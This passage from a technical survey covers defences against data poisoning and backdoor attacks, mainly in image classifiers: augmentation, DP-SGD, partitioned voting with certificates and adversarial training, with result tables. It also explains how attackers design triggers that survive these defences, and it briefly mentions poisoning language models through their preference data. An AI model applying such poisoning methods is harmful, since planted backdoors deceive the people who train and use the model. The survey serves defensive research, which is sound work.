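The noise can still help in practice. Borgnia and colleagues found that MaxUp with noise at a scale of 16/255 completely stopped the adaptive version of Witches' Brew. This result is purely experimental, because they proved nothing about noise combined with MaxUp or CutMix. They suggest that such defences outperform their guarantees because the worst case that the guarantees describe rarely occurs.

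### Which triggers survive

Like cropping, a CutMix box can remove a small patch but only part of an overlay or warp that covers the whole image. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) compares mixup and cutout on six triggers. In these tests, the defender fine-tuned an already backdoored model on a clean set 5% as large as the training set, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on poisoned data.

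| Trigger | Attack success before | After mixup | After cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 68.22% | 28.17% |
| Trojan (small patch) | 100% | 96.20% | 50.22% |
| Label-consistent (small patch) | 99.21% | 93.77% | 73.33% |
| Blended (whole image) | 99.97% | 99.11% | 15.30% |
| SIG (stripes over the whole image) | 99.91% | 52.11% | 99.95% |
| Refool (reflection over the whole image) | 95.16% | 8.76% | 91.86% |

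The paper concludes that an augmentation works when the altered images resemble the trigger. Mixup was best against Refool, and it adds a faint second picture to an image, much as Refool's reflections do. The Blended result fits this explanation poorly, because cutting out a 3-by-3 square looks nothing like noise over the whole image. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied rotation, blur, cropping and many other augmentations to triggered test images, and found none that stopped all three of the attacks it tested.

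An attacker can also design the trigger to survive augmentation. Turner and colleagues found that ordinary flips and small crops made a patch in one corner nearly useless. They then copied the patch to all four corners, so that it survived every flip and stayed partly visible after every crop. Augmentation now increased the attack's success, perhaps because it made the ordinary task harder and the trigger more useful by comparison. *INK* (2023) reports a similar pattern for LIRA and Narcissus, two attacks whose designers had included augmentations when creating the triggers. Both generally withstood image distortions better than WaNet did.

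Some attacks leave no trigger in the training data for augmentation to break. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) altered 1% of CIFAR-10 almost invisibly, so that training on those images pushed the network's weights in the same direction as training on patched images with false labels. The patch appeared only at test time. Mixup reduced attack success only from 85.27% to 69.75%. An older hidden-trigger attack was easier to stop, with CutMix reducing its success from 60% to 10% in *DP-InstaHide*. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) does better against Sleeper Agent by adding both random noise and noise chosen to leave the network's predictions unchanged. This lowered attack success from 83.48% to 21.52% and accuracy from 91.56% to 89.76%.

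The augmentation code can itself introduce the backdoor. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote augmentation functions that secretly changed the label whenever they applied a certain transformation. On CIFAR-10, a 45-degree rotation or a blur then worked as a trigger 100% of the time, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Rance and colleagues expect strong augmentation to be a weaker defence here, since a later transformation does not undo the rotation. Anyone who uses augmentation as a defence should therefore check where the code comes from.

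### How to notice that augmentation has failed

Clean accuracy doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. The model trained with mixup on Sleeper Agent data was 91.32% accurate on clean images, less than a percentage point below the undefended model.

Accuracy on each class can expose poisoning when almost every training image of a class carries a patch. The model will do very badly on that class if trained without CutMix and much better if trained with it. The test images have to come from an independent source, because images held out from the poisoned dataset would contain the patch too.

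A defender can learn more by planting a few triggers on purpose. This takes one extra training run:

1. Add a corner patch to a few hundred training images, a faint overlay to a few hundred others and a warp to a third group. Give each group its own false label.
2. Train with the planned augmentation and measure how often each trigger works on test images.
3. Discard this model, and train the real one without the planted images.

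If the planted overlay still works, an attacker's overlay probably would too. If all three planted triggers fail, the defender has evidence that the augmentation breaks those kinds of trigger at that poisoning rate, but not that it would break a trigger designed to survive it or one that never appears in the training data.

Augmentation can also be combined with filtering. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) found that a variant of CutMix improved the results of two methods that filter out poisoned images in self-supervised training.

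### Why text has no obvious equivalent

A network can learn from the average of two photographs, but words such as "ship" and "frog" can't be averaged directly. A defender could average the vectors a model uses to represent them, though this, like mixup, would leave the whole trigger in place at reduced strength.

Deleting and splicing words are the text counterparts of cutout and CutMix. They can break up a trigger phrase, but they can also change the meaning. A film review that loses the word "not" may need the opposite label. When a language model is learning to predict the next word, splicing also changes which word it learns to predict.

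Paraphrasing is a closer match, because it changes the wording and mostly keeps the meaning. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that it stops only some kinds of poison. A rare phrase may well disappear in a paraphrase, but a trigger based on the topic of a text would survive, because a good paraphrase preserves the topic.

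## Limiting the influence of any one training example

A defender can limit how much any single training example can change the model. DP-SGD does this within each training step. Partitioned training uses each example to train only one of many models, then combines their predictions by vote. Neither method requires finding the poisoned examples, and each comes with a mathematical guarantee. On photographs, however, the guarantees cover only a few poisoned examples, and the methods greatly reduce accuracy.

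### The DP-SGD update

An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes this step:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example in the batch $B$ separately.
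2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, the clipping norm, and keep its direction: $\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min(1,\, C/\lVert g_i\rVert)$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise, and move the weights $\theta$ with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}\bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is measured relative to $C$, so $\sigma = 0.1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of $0.1C$ to each weight's total. Computing a separate gradient for each example takes more memory and time than computing only the average. The network also can't use batch normalisation, a common layer that mixes information between the examples in a batch.

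### The guarantee and how quickly it runs out

A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. As with noisy mixed images, a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. The extra term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

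To apply this to a backdoor, let $S$ be the models that call one particular patched ship a cat. Let $p_0$ be the probability of getting such a model from clean data, and $p_k$ the probability after an attacker has replaced $k$ examples. Replacing them one at a time gives $p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta$, then $p_2 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_1 + \delta$, and so on. After $k$ steps,

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

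The table gives the highest probability of "cat" that the definition allows when $p_0$ is 1% and $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$. Each entry is the lower of two limits, one from applying the definition to "cat" and the other from applying it to "not cat".

| Privacy parameter | 1 poisoned example | 5 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.11% | 1.65% | 99.3% |
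| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 1.65% | 12.2% | 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.72% | 99.3% | 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |

The bound grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, so it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. To keep the probability below 10% against the 75 images that were enough for Turner and colleagues' patch attack, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.03. Some software defines neighbouring datasets by adding or removing an example instead of replacing one. An altered image then counts as two changes, so the same guarantee covers half as many altered images.

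Most tests of DP-SGD as a backdoor defence use far too little noise for any of these limits to apply. Any protection they measure is an empirical effect of clipping and noise, and an attacker may find a way around it. Research on the guarantee itself continues, for example in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

### What poisoned gradients look like

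In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) make the case for using DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee. They argue that the gradients of poisoned examples are longer than those of clean ones and point in a different direction, so a defence should reduce both differences. They call this gradient shaping and use DP-SGD as a ready-made way to do it.

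Poisoned and clean gradients differed in length and direction in two experiments on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. In the first, pictures of coats were laid over pictures of dresses, and the label "dress" was kept. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed partly against them. In the second, a network that had already learned the clean data was trained further after a white square was added to 1% of the training images and these were labelled "coat". The poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones at first. By the end, their length was close to zero relative to the clean ones, and they were roughly at right angles to them.

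Only the second experiment resembles a backdoor, and it suggests a limit to clipping. Large gradients appear only while the network is learning the trigger. Clipping can slow that stage, but it doesn't change the gradients' direction, which is much the same for all the patched images.

Hong and colleagues did not test DP-SGD against triggers. They tested it against four other kinds of poisoning, with mixed results:

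- **Random label flips.** With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, a simple two-class model lost 2.8% of its accuracy in ordinary training and 1.1% with a clipping norm of 4. Adding noise did not help further.
- **An optimised attack on overall accuracy.** Clipping never helped, and a norm of 2 increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. This attack used thousands of copies of just three images, which the researchers consider unrealistic.
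- **One poisoned example aimed at one test input.** On a dataset of shopping records, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the attack's success from 46.58% to 9.33%. On CIFAR-10 the same norm cut it from 50% to 21% but cost almost half of the model's accuracy. A setting with noise gave about the same protection for 15% of the accuracy.
- **Several poisoned examples aimed at one test input.** On the shopping records, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping norm. The attacker only needed more poison, 5.43 examples on average instead of 1.08. Enough noise to cut success to 7.14% destroyed three-quarters of the accuracy.

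The last result is the most relevant to backdoors, which nearly always use many poisoned examples. Several poisoned examples in the same batch can together make up for the clipping of each one, and the direction their gradients share survives the noise.

A rough calculation for image classifiers leads to the same conclusion. If a batch of 128 images contains six patched ones, their clipped gradients can add up to as much as $6C$ in their shared direction. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise in that direction is typically about $0.1C$. Across all of a ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, however, the noise has a length of about $330C$, more than twice the most that the whole batch could contribute. The noise is therefore large overall but small in the direction of the trigger. Fine distinctions, such as between cats and dogs, probably depend on many weaker gradients, so the noise would damage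 them before it disrupted the backdoor.

### Why published results disagree

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) reported the first results for backdoors. With clipping at $C = 1$, attack success stayed below 0.5% at every noise level and poisoning rate tested. Differential privacy also made the poisoned examples easier to detect, because a model that cannot fit rare examples leaves them with a high loss. According to Huang and colleagues, however, the original experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to learn than photographs.

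Later tests on CIFAR-10 seem to contradict both this result and one another:

| Test | Attack | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 | BadNets, 5% poisoned | 0.5 | 44.24% | 14.56% |
| Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022 | Average of seven backdoors, 1% or 5% poisoned | 0.1 | 70.74% | 75.51% |
| Borgnia and colleagues, 2020 | Targeted attack without a trigger, 1% poisoned | 0.05 | 81.62% | 1%, or 40% if adaptive |

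The second row comes from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022). This is a different group from Gao, Bai and colleagues, who designed adaptive splitting.

The first two rows disagree mostly because of the noise level. Huang and colleagues tried nine noise levels with $C = 1$ and reported the one with the largest gap between accuracy and attack success, which a real defender could not do. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, for six of the nine levels. The label-consistent columns are for the weaker of two levels of pixel change.

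| Noise level | BadNets, 5% poisoned | Label-consistent, 0.6% poisoned | Label-consistent, 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.78% / 100% | 89.69% / 88.79% | 89.40% / 97.95% |
| 0.05 | 81.04% / 100% | 82.25% / 4.30% | 81.25% / 99.42% |
| 0.1 | 69.77% / 100% | 70.24% / 6.68% | 69.87% / 80.32% |
| 0.3 | 52.48% / 99.99% | 53.41% / 8.80% | 53.16% / 69.04% |
| 0.5 | 44.24% / 14.56% | 43.82% / 3.51% | 44.28% / 7.97% |
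| 1 | 35.16% / 32.27% | 36.65% / 16.04% | 36.28% / 16.27% |

At a noise level of 0.1, the two groups got similar results. The BadNets attack succeeded 100% of the time in one test, with model accuracy at 69.77%, and 99.90% of the time in the other, with accuracy at 71.40%. Gao, Wu and colleagues do not give their clipping norm, so the settings may not match exactly.

Clipping alone (top row of the table) left BadNets fully effective, with accuracy about five points below the undefended 94.92%. Noise stopped BadNets only when the model had become wrong more than half the time. The 14.56% attack success rate is hard to interpret, because ordinary mistakes could account for much of it if a very noisy model favours some classes over others. That would also explain why attack success rose again at the highest noise level.

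The poisoning rate matters as much as the noise. At a noise level of 0.05, the label-consistent attack succeeded 4.30% of the time with 300 poisoned images and 99.42% of the time with 1,250. The 4.30% rate is the best result for DP-SGD in the table, although accuracy was more than 12 points below the undefended model's.

The attack success rates that Gao, Wu and colleagues averaged also varied widely by trigger. A 2-by-2 patch of random pixels succeeded 4.13% of the time, the Hello Kitty overlay 67.93%, and a 2-by-2 checkerboard 99.69%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, DP-SGD cut average accuracy from 75.89% to 23.24%, and the attacks still succeeded 48.00% of the time.

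DP-SGD did even worse on larger photographs. Huang and colleagues found that the Blended attack succeeded at least 82% of the time on their ImageNet subset at every noise level they tested, even when accuracy had fallen to 22%.

Borgnia and colleagues' result applies to Witches' Brew, the targeted attack without a trigger. A little noise can disturb the small, precisely aimed gradients that attack depends on, whereas a patch is an obvious pattern that the network can learn in many ways. With less noise (0.01), accuracy was 91.33%, but the basic attack succeeded 77% of the time and the adaptive one 86%.

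For photographs, DP-SGD is a poor choice against a patch or overlay that appears in several per cent of the training data. It is more likely to work when only a few hundred images are poisoned, or when the task is easy enough to learn despite the noise DP-SGD adds.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Deep partition aggregation gives a guarantee that shrinks more slowly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the procedure:

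1. Choose a number of parts, $k$. Compute a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use the remainder after division by $k$ to assign the example to a part.
2. Sort the examples within each part, fix the random seed, and train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all $k$ models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in the list of classes.

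Each example's assignment depends only on the example itself. If the defender instead dealt out examples in order, inserting one image could shift all the later ones into different parts and change every model. The sorting and the fixed seed serve a similar purpose by ensuring that the same part always produces the same model.

Adding or removing one training example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, and the gap between them shrinks by two. If the winner $c$ has $n_c$ votes, its lead survives any

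$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This number $\rho$ is the certificate for that input.

Suppose CIFAR-10 is split into 250 parts of about 200 images each, with one model trained on each part. For one test image, 120 models vote "ship", 70 vote "cat", and the other 60 vote for other classes. "Cat" comes before "ship" in CIFAR-10's list and would win a tie, so the certificate is $(120-71)/2$, rounded down to 24. If 24 models switch from "ship" to "cat", "ship" still wins by 96 to 94. If one more switches, the vote is tied at 95 and "cat" wins.

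Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be added to another. A certificate of 24 therefore covers 12 altered images. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models covers only 125 changes, or 62 altered images, which is fewer than the 75 in Turner and colleagues' patch attack.

### What the certificate means for a triggered input

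The certificate applies to only one input, and adding the trigger to a picture makes it a different input. Suppose the patch hides part of the ship and the vote becomes 100 to 90. The certificate for the patched picture is then only 4, which guarantees that adding or removing up to four training examples would not have changed the answer for that picture.

The guarantee is only that the prediction matches what clean training would produce, so it can still be wrong. If models trained on clean data would also mistake the patched ship for a cat, the certified prediction will be "cat". Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the defence covers backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

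A defender can compute the certificate from models trained on suspect data, because the theorem also guarantees that no clean dataset within $\rho$ changes of the actual one would have given a different answer. But a large certificate is reassuring only if the attacker made at most $\rho$ changes, and the defender doesn't know how many the attacker made. In the running example, 2,500 patched images spread over 250 parts would put about ten in each. If nearly all the models learned the backdoor, they would call a patched ship a cat almost unanimously. The certificate would be above 100, but the attacker would have made more changes than that.

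Published certificates are also computed for ordinary test images, so they do not show how large the margins are once a trigger is present. They are pessimistic in one respect, because they allow the attacker a different set of poisoned examples for each test image, whereas a real backdoor has to work on many images with the same set.

### Accuracy and compute

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger certificate, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of added or removed training examples at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

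| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Training time, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 300 minutes |

The times are for a single graphics processor, and a defender with several can train the parts in parallel. The best median certificate, 9, covers four altered images out of 50,000, and accuracy at that setting is about 25 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-18's. Results are much better on easier tasks such as MNIST, where 1,200 parts gave 95.85% accuracy and a median certificate of 448.

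Wang and Feizi tested the method at a larger scale, on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, so total training time fell from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for 16. Classifying the 50,000 test images took up to eight times as long. Accuracy over the 1,000 classes fell from 52.53% to 35.92% with three parts and to 18.29% with 16.

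A defender can estimate this loss of accuracy before running the whole procedure by training one model on a fraction $1/k$ of the data. With the data split into three parts, a single model reached 32.88% accuracy, only three points below the vote. If the single model is not accurate enough, the vote probably won't be either.

### Protection beyond the certificate

The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Real attacks usually need more, so voting can help even when the certificate no longer applies. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the middle of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, gave them all the same label, and measured how often the backdoor worked:

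| Patch | Poisoned images | One model | Vote of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

With 16 parts, no certificate can cover more than 8 poisoned examples. The paper attributes the protection beyond that to how few poisoned examples each model sees. Splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each part about the same but divides the number of poisoned images by 16, and a network must see a certain number of them to learn a faint trigger. It needs very few to learn a conspicuous one, and with 384 poisoned images, or about 24 per part, the large patch succeeded 97.25% of the time against the vote.

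### Larger certificates and what they leave out

The largest certificates for CIFAR-10 cover only attackers who change labels. Levine and Feizi also describe a version for this case, in which all the models share features that SimCLR learned from the whole dataset without labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.02% accurate and the median certificate was 392 changed labels. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds a patch to images, because an altered image can affect the shared features and therefore every model. A defender with a feature extractor from a trusted outside source could avoid this problem, because poisoned images would then affect only the small classifiers trained on the parts that contain them.

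*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates with an arrangement that uses each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes about $n$ clean examples to learn, any defence can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. If the conjecture is true, partitioned voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. Improving the guarantees by more than that factor would then require models that learn from less data.

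*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one changed label always flips a model's vote. It calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest changes that could overturn the ensemble's vote. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, this method certified the vote against a median of 219 changed labels when the data was split into 10 parts, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. A single model trained on all the data did better than the vote in several of the paper's tests, which raises the question of whether splitting the data is necessary.

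Both medians are lower than the 392 from 2020, but the numbers are not directly comparable because the medians come from different models and include only the test images that the model classifies correctly. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it again covers changed labels, not triggers.

When data is scarce, splitting it may leave no useful guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies splitting to networks that learn from graphs, such as papers linked by citations. If an attacker can change both labels and links, the data can be split into only about 10 parts, and hardly any predictions remain certified against even one change.

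Partitioned voting also extends to models that write text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has 20 language models vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers manipulated 10% of the preference data (human choices between possible answers) to make a one-billion-parameter model bring up a chosen subject. For one subject, the vote cut attack success from 35.7% to 1.49%. This protection is empirical, because 10% is far more poisoned data than a vote of 20 models can certify against.

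## Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that someone alters after training, often invisibly, to make the network misclassify them. A backdoor's trigger is also a small change to an image. Adversarial training can weaken or strengthen the backdoor, depending largely on whether the changes used in training can disrupt or imitate the trigger.

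### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the loss on each image as it is. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \; \max_{v \in V_j} \; L(v, y_j; w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $y_j$ for the label of image $j$, and $V_j$ for the set of permitted versions of that image. $V_j$ usually contains every image whose pixel values are all within a budget $\varepsilon$ of the original's. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

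Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for the worst version. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that exceeds the budget, and repeats this five or ten times. The network then trains on the result with the original label. Each repetition needs another pass through the network, which slows training. In one test by Geiping and colleagues, adversarial training took 42 minutes instead of 8.

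Suppose the network has begun to link the corner patch to "cat". Adding the patch to a clean image of a ship may then raise the loss more than any other change. Training on the patched image with the label "ship" would weaken the link. But this works only if the perturbation budget is large enough to draw the patch. A white patch on a dark corner changes pixels by almost the full 255 levels, so a budget of 8/255 allows only a faint trace of it. A Blended overlay at 10% strength changes no pixel by more than about 26/255, so a small budget can imitate or cancel much more of it.

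The poisoned images cause a further problem if the perturbation budget is too small to erase the patch. Every altered version of a patched ship then still shows the patch, and the model is still trained to label the ship "cat".

### When it strengthens a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested a simple clean-label attack. They put a small sticker in the bottom right corner of images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. They poisoned half of the target class in each dataset, which is 5% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only about 0.05% for ImageNet. For adversarial training, they used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on the other two.

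| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training raised attack success on all three datasets and let the attacker use less poison or a smaller trigger. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

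Training for provable robustness did not help either. Interval bound propagation trains a network so that calculated limits on its outputs prove that no change within the budget can alter certain predictions, but the proof does not cover changes outside the budget. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this training raised attack success from 81.8% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features that each kind of network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on faint pixel patterns that predict the class but that a small change can destroy. An adversarially trained network has to rely on features that survive such changes, and a sticker that always appears with one label is one of these. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the adversarially trained network's predictions followed the visible shapes in the pictures more closely than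 the ordinary network's maps did.

The label-consistent attack, which distorts pictures of cats before patching them, suggests another explanation. Adversarial training distorts every picture, including the patched cats, so it probably strengthens the attack in the same way. This would explain why the increase is so large for a clean-label patch, which is otherwise a weak attack. A dirty-label sticker already succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, so adversarial training could not raise its success rate.

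The meta-review from NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, called the phenomenon interesting but questioned the word "trade-off". The reviewers thought the experiments supported a narrower claim, that robust networks use different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class label. For a defender, a true trade-off would mean that every gain in adversarial robustness weakens protection against backdoors, whereas the narrower claim leaves room for a kind of adversarial training that disrupts the trigger.

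### Filtering gets harder and unlearning easier

Weng and colleagues also tested two filters that look for poisoned images in a network's internal activations. Spectral signatures removes the images furthest from the centre of their class, and activation clustering splits each class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. For an ordinary network and a dirty-label sticker on 5% of CIFAR-10, 81.6% of the images removed by spectral signatures were poisoned, as were 100% of those removed by activation clustering. For an adversarially trained network and the clean-label sticker, the figures were 50.1% and 48.2%.

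Those last two figures are no better than chance, because half of the target class was poisoned. At 1% poisoning, a tenth of the class was poisoned, and the filters scored 10.6% and 9.59%. However, the comparison changed both the attack and the training method, so it does not show how much adversarial training contributed to the failure.

Removing the backdoor after training worked better. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model, adds it to images of all classes, and fine-tunes the model until the trigger no longer affects its predictions. It is less effective against complicated triggers on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a complicated watermark from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the attack still succeeded 39.8% of the time on the ordinary network and 4.0%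 on the adversarially trained one. The trigger it recovered from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real one. In these tests, the ordinary network was again trained on poisoned data with dirty labels, and the adversarially trained one on poisoned data with clean labels.

### The type and size of the change

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, argues that Weng and colleagues' finding is incomplete. Gao, Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10, using several types of perturbation and several size limits for each.

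When adversarial training used pixel-bounded changes with a budget of 12/255, a clean-label checkerboard patch still succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success dropped close to zero, but accuracy was only about 70%. These experiments used 0.5% poisoned data, a tenth as much as Weng and colleagues used, who also varied the budget and reported the same harmful trend throughout. A budget of 16/255 may therefore not be enough when more of the data is poisoned.

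Spatial adversarial training moves an image's pixels instead of changing their values, searching for the small warp that most raises the loss. Gao, Wu and colleagues suggest that it works against patches because a warp easily distorts them. Pixel-bounded training stopped the Blended attack, whose overlay covers the whole image, but spatial training did not.

Random warps and random noise would be much cheaper, since they need no search. The researchers compared them with adversarial changes that had a similar effect on accuracy:

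| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | Worst-case warps | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random warps | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Worst-case pixel changes, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Searching for the worst case clearly helps. Stronger random warps cut the patch's success rate to 9.89%, with an accuracy of 80.49%, which may suit a defender who cannot run the search. Every type of adversarial training tested easily stopped WaNet, whose own trigger is a warp.

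### Composite adversarial training

A defender does not know whether the trigger is a patch or an overlay. Gao, Wu and colleagues therefore combined pixel-bounded changes, with a budget of only 2/255, and worst-case warps in the same training run. For these tests they switched the patch attacks to dirty labels and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with patches or 5% with whole-image triggers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success:

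| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch, 3 by 3 | 81.28% / 2.60% | 55.91% / 1.61% |
| Checkerboard patch, 2 by 2 | 81.51% / 1.83% | 57.07% / 0.57% |
| Random patch, 2 by 2 | 82.01% / 1.40% | 56.91% / 0.46% |
| Label-consistent | 82.20% / 0.18% | 56.71% / 0.04% |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 82.11% / 3.74% | 55.92% / 6.69% |
| Blended, random pattern | 80.71% / 5.48% | 57.26% / 22.88% |
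| WaNet | 81.37% / 1.82% | 53.46% / 5.94% |
| Average | 81.60% / 2.44% | 56.18% / 5.46% |
| Average without a defence | 94.41% / 97.24% | 75.89% / 97.85% |

On CIFAR-10, a model with 81.60% accuracy would assign about 2% of images from other classes to the target class through ordinary mistakes, so an average of 2.44% is little evidence of a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, ordinary mistakes would account for less than half a percentage point, and the random overlay backdoor clearly survived in part.

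The defence more than triples the CIFAR-10 model's mistakes on ordinary images and lowers CIFAR-100 accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. It still stopped attacks much better than anti-backdoor learning and DP-SGD in the same comparison, where their average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were 61.16% and 75.51%. Neural attention distillation kept more accuracy, 88.20%, with an average attack success of 7.77%, but it needs clean images.

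Both parts of the combination are necessary. Warps alone reduced the Blended attack's success rate only to about 80%, and pixel-bounded changes alone failed against patches. Replacing the pixel bound with a limit on how much the image changes, as measured by a trained network, worked about equally well, as long as training still included warps.

### Attacks designed for adversarial training

Gao, Wu and colleagues tried to break adversarial training with an adaptive attack. They altered 1% of the training images so that a model trained adversarially on the data would respond to a patch that never appears in it. The strongest version of the attack succeeded 48.68% of the time after ordinary training and 2.49% after pixel-bounded adversarial training at 8/255. This is weak evidence of security because the attack was unreliable even without a defence, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty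 of the optimisation. They also report these results only for pixel-bounded training, not for training that includes warps.

Grond, a later attack from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), did better against adversarial training. It uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger. Adversarial training made three different CIFAR-10 networks much more accurate on images perturbed with PGD, but did not reduce Grond's success. A trigger can therefore survive adversarial training even when it is the kind of change the training is meant to resist.

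### Training against simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues changed what the inner search imitates. Instead of simulating someone who alters images at test time, it simulates someone who poisons the training set. Each batch is handled as follows:

1. Divide the batch at random into images that will play the poison and images that will play the attacker's targets. About three-quarters become poison.
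2. Choose a false label for the targets, and run five steps of a known poisoning attack to find changes to the poison images that would push the network towards that label.
3. Train on the altered poison images and the targets together, all with their original labels.

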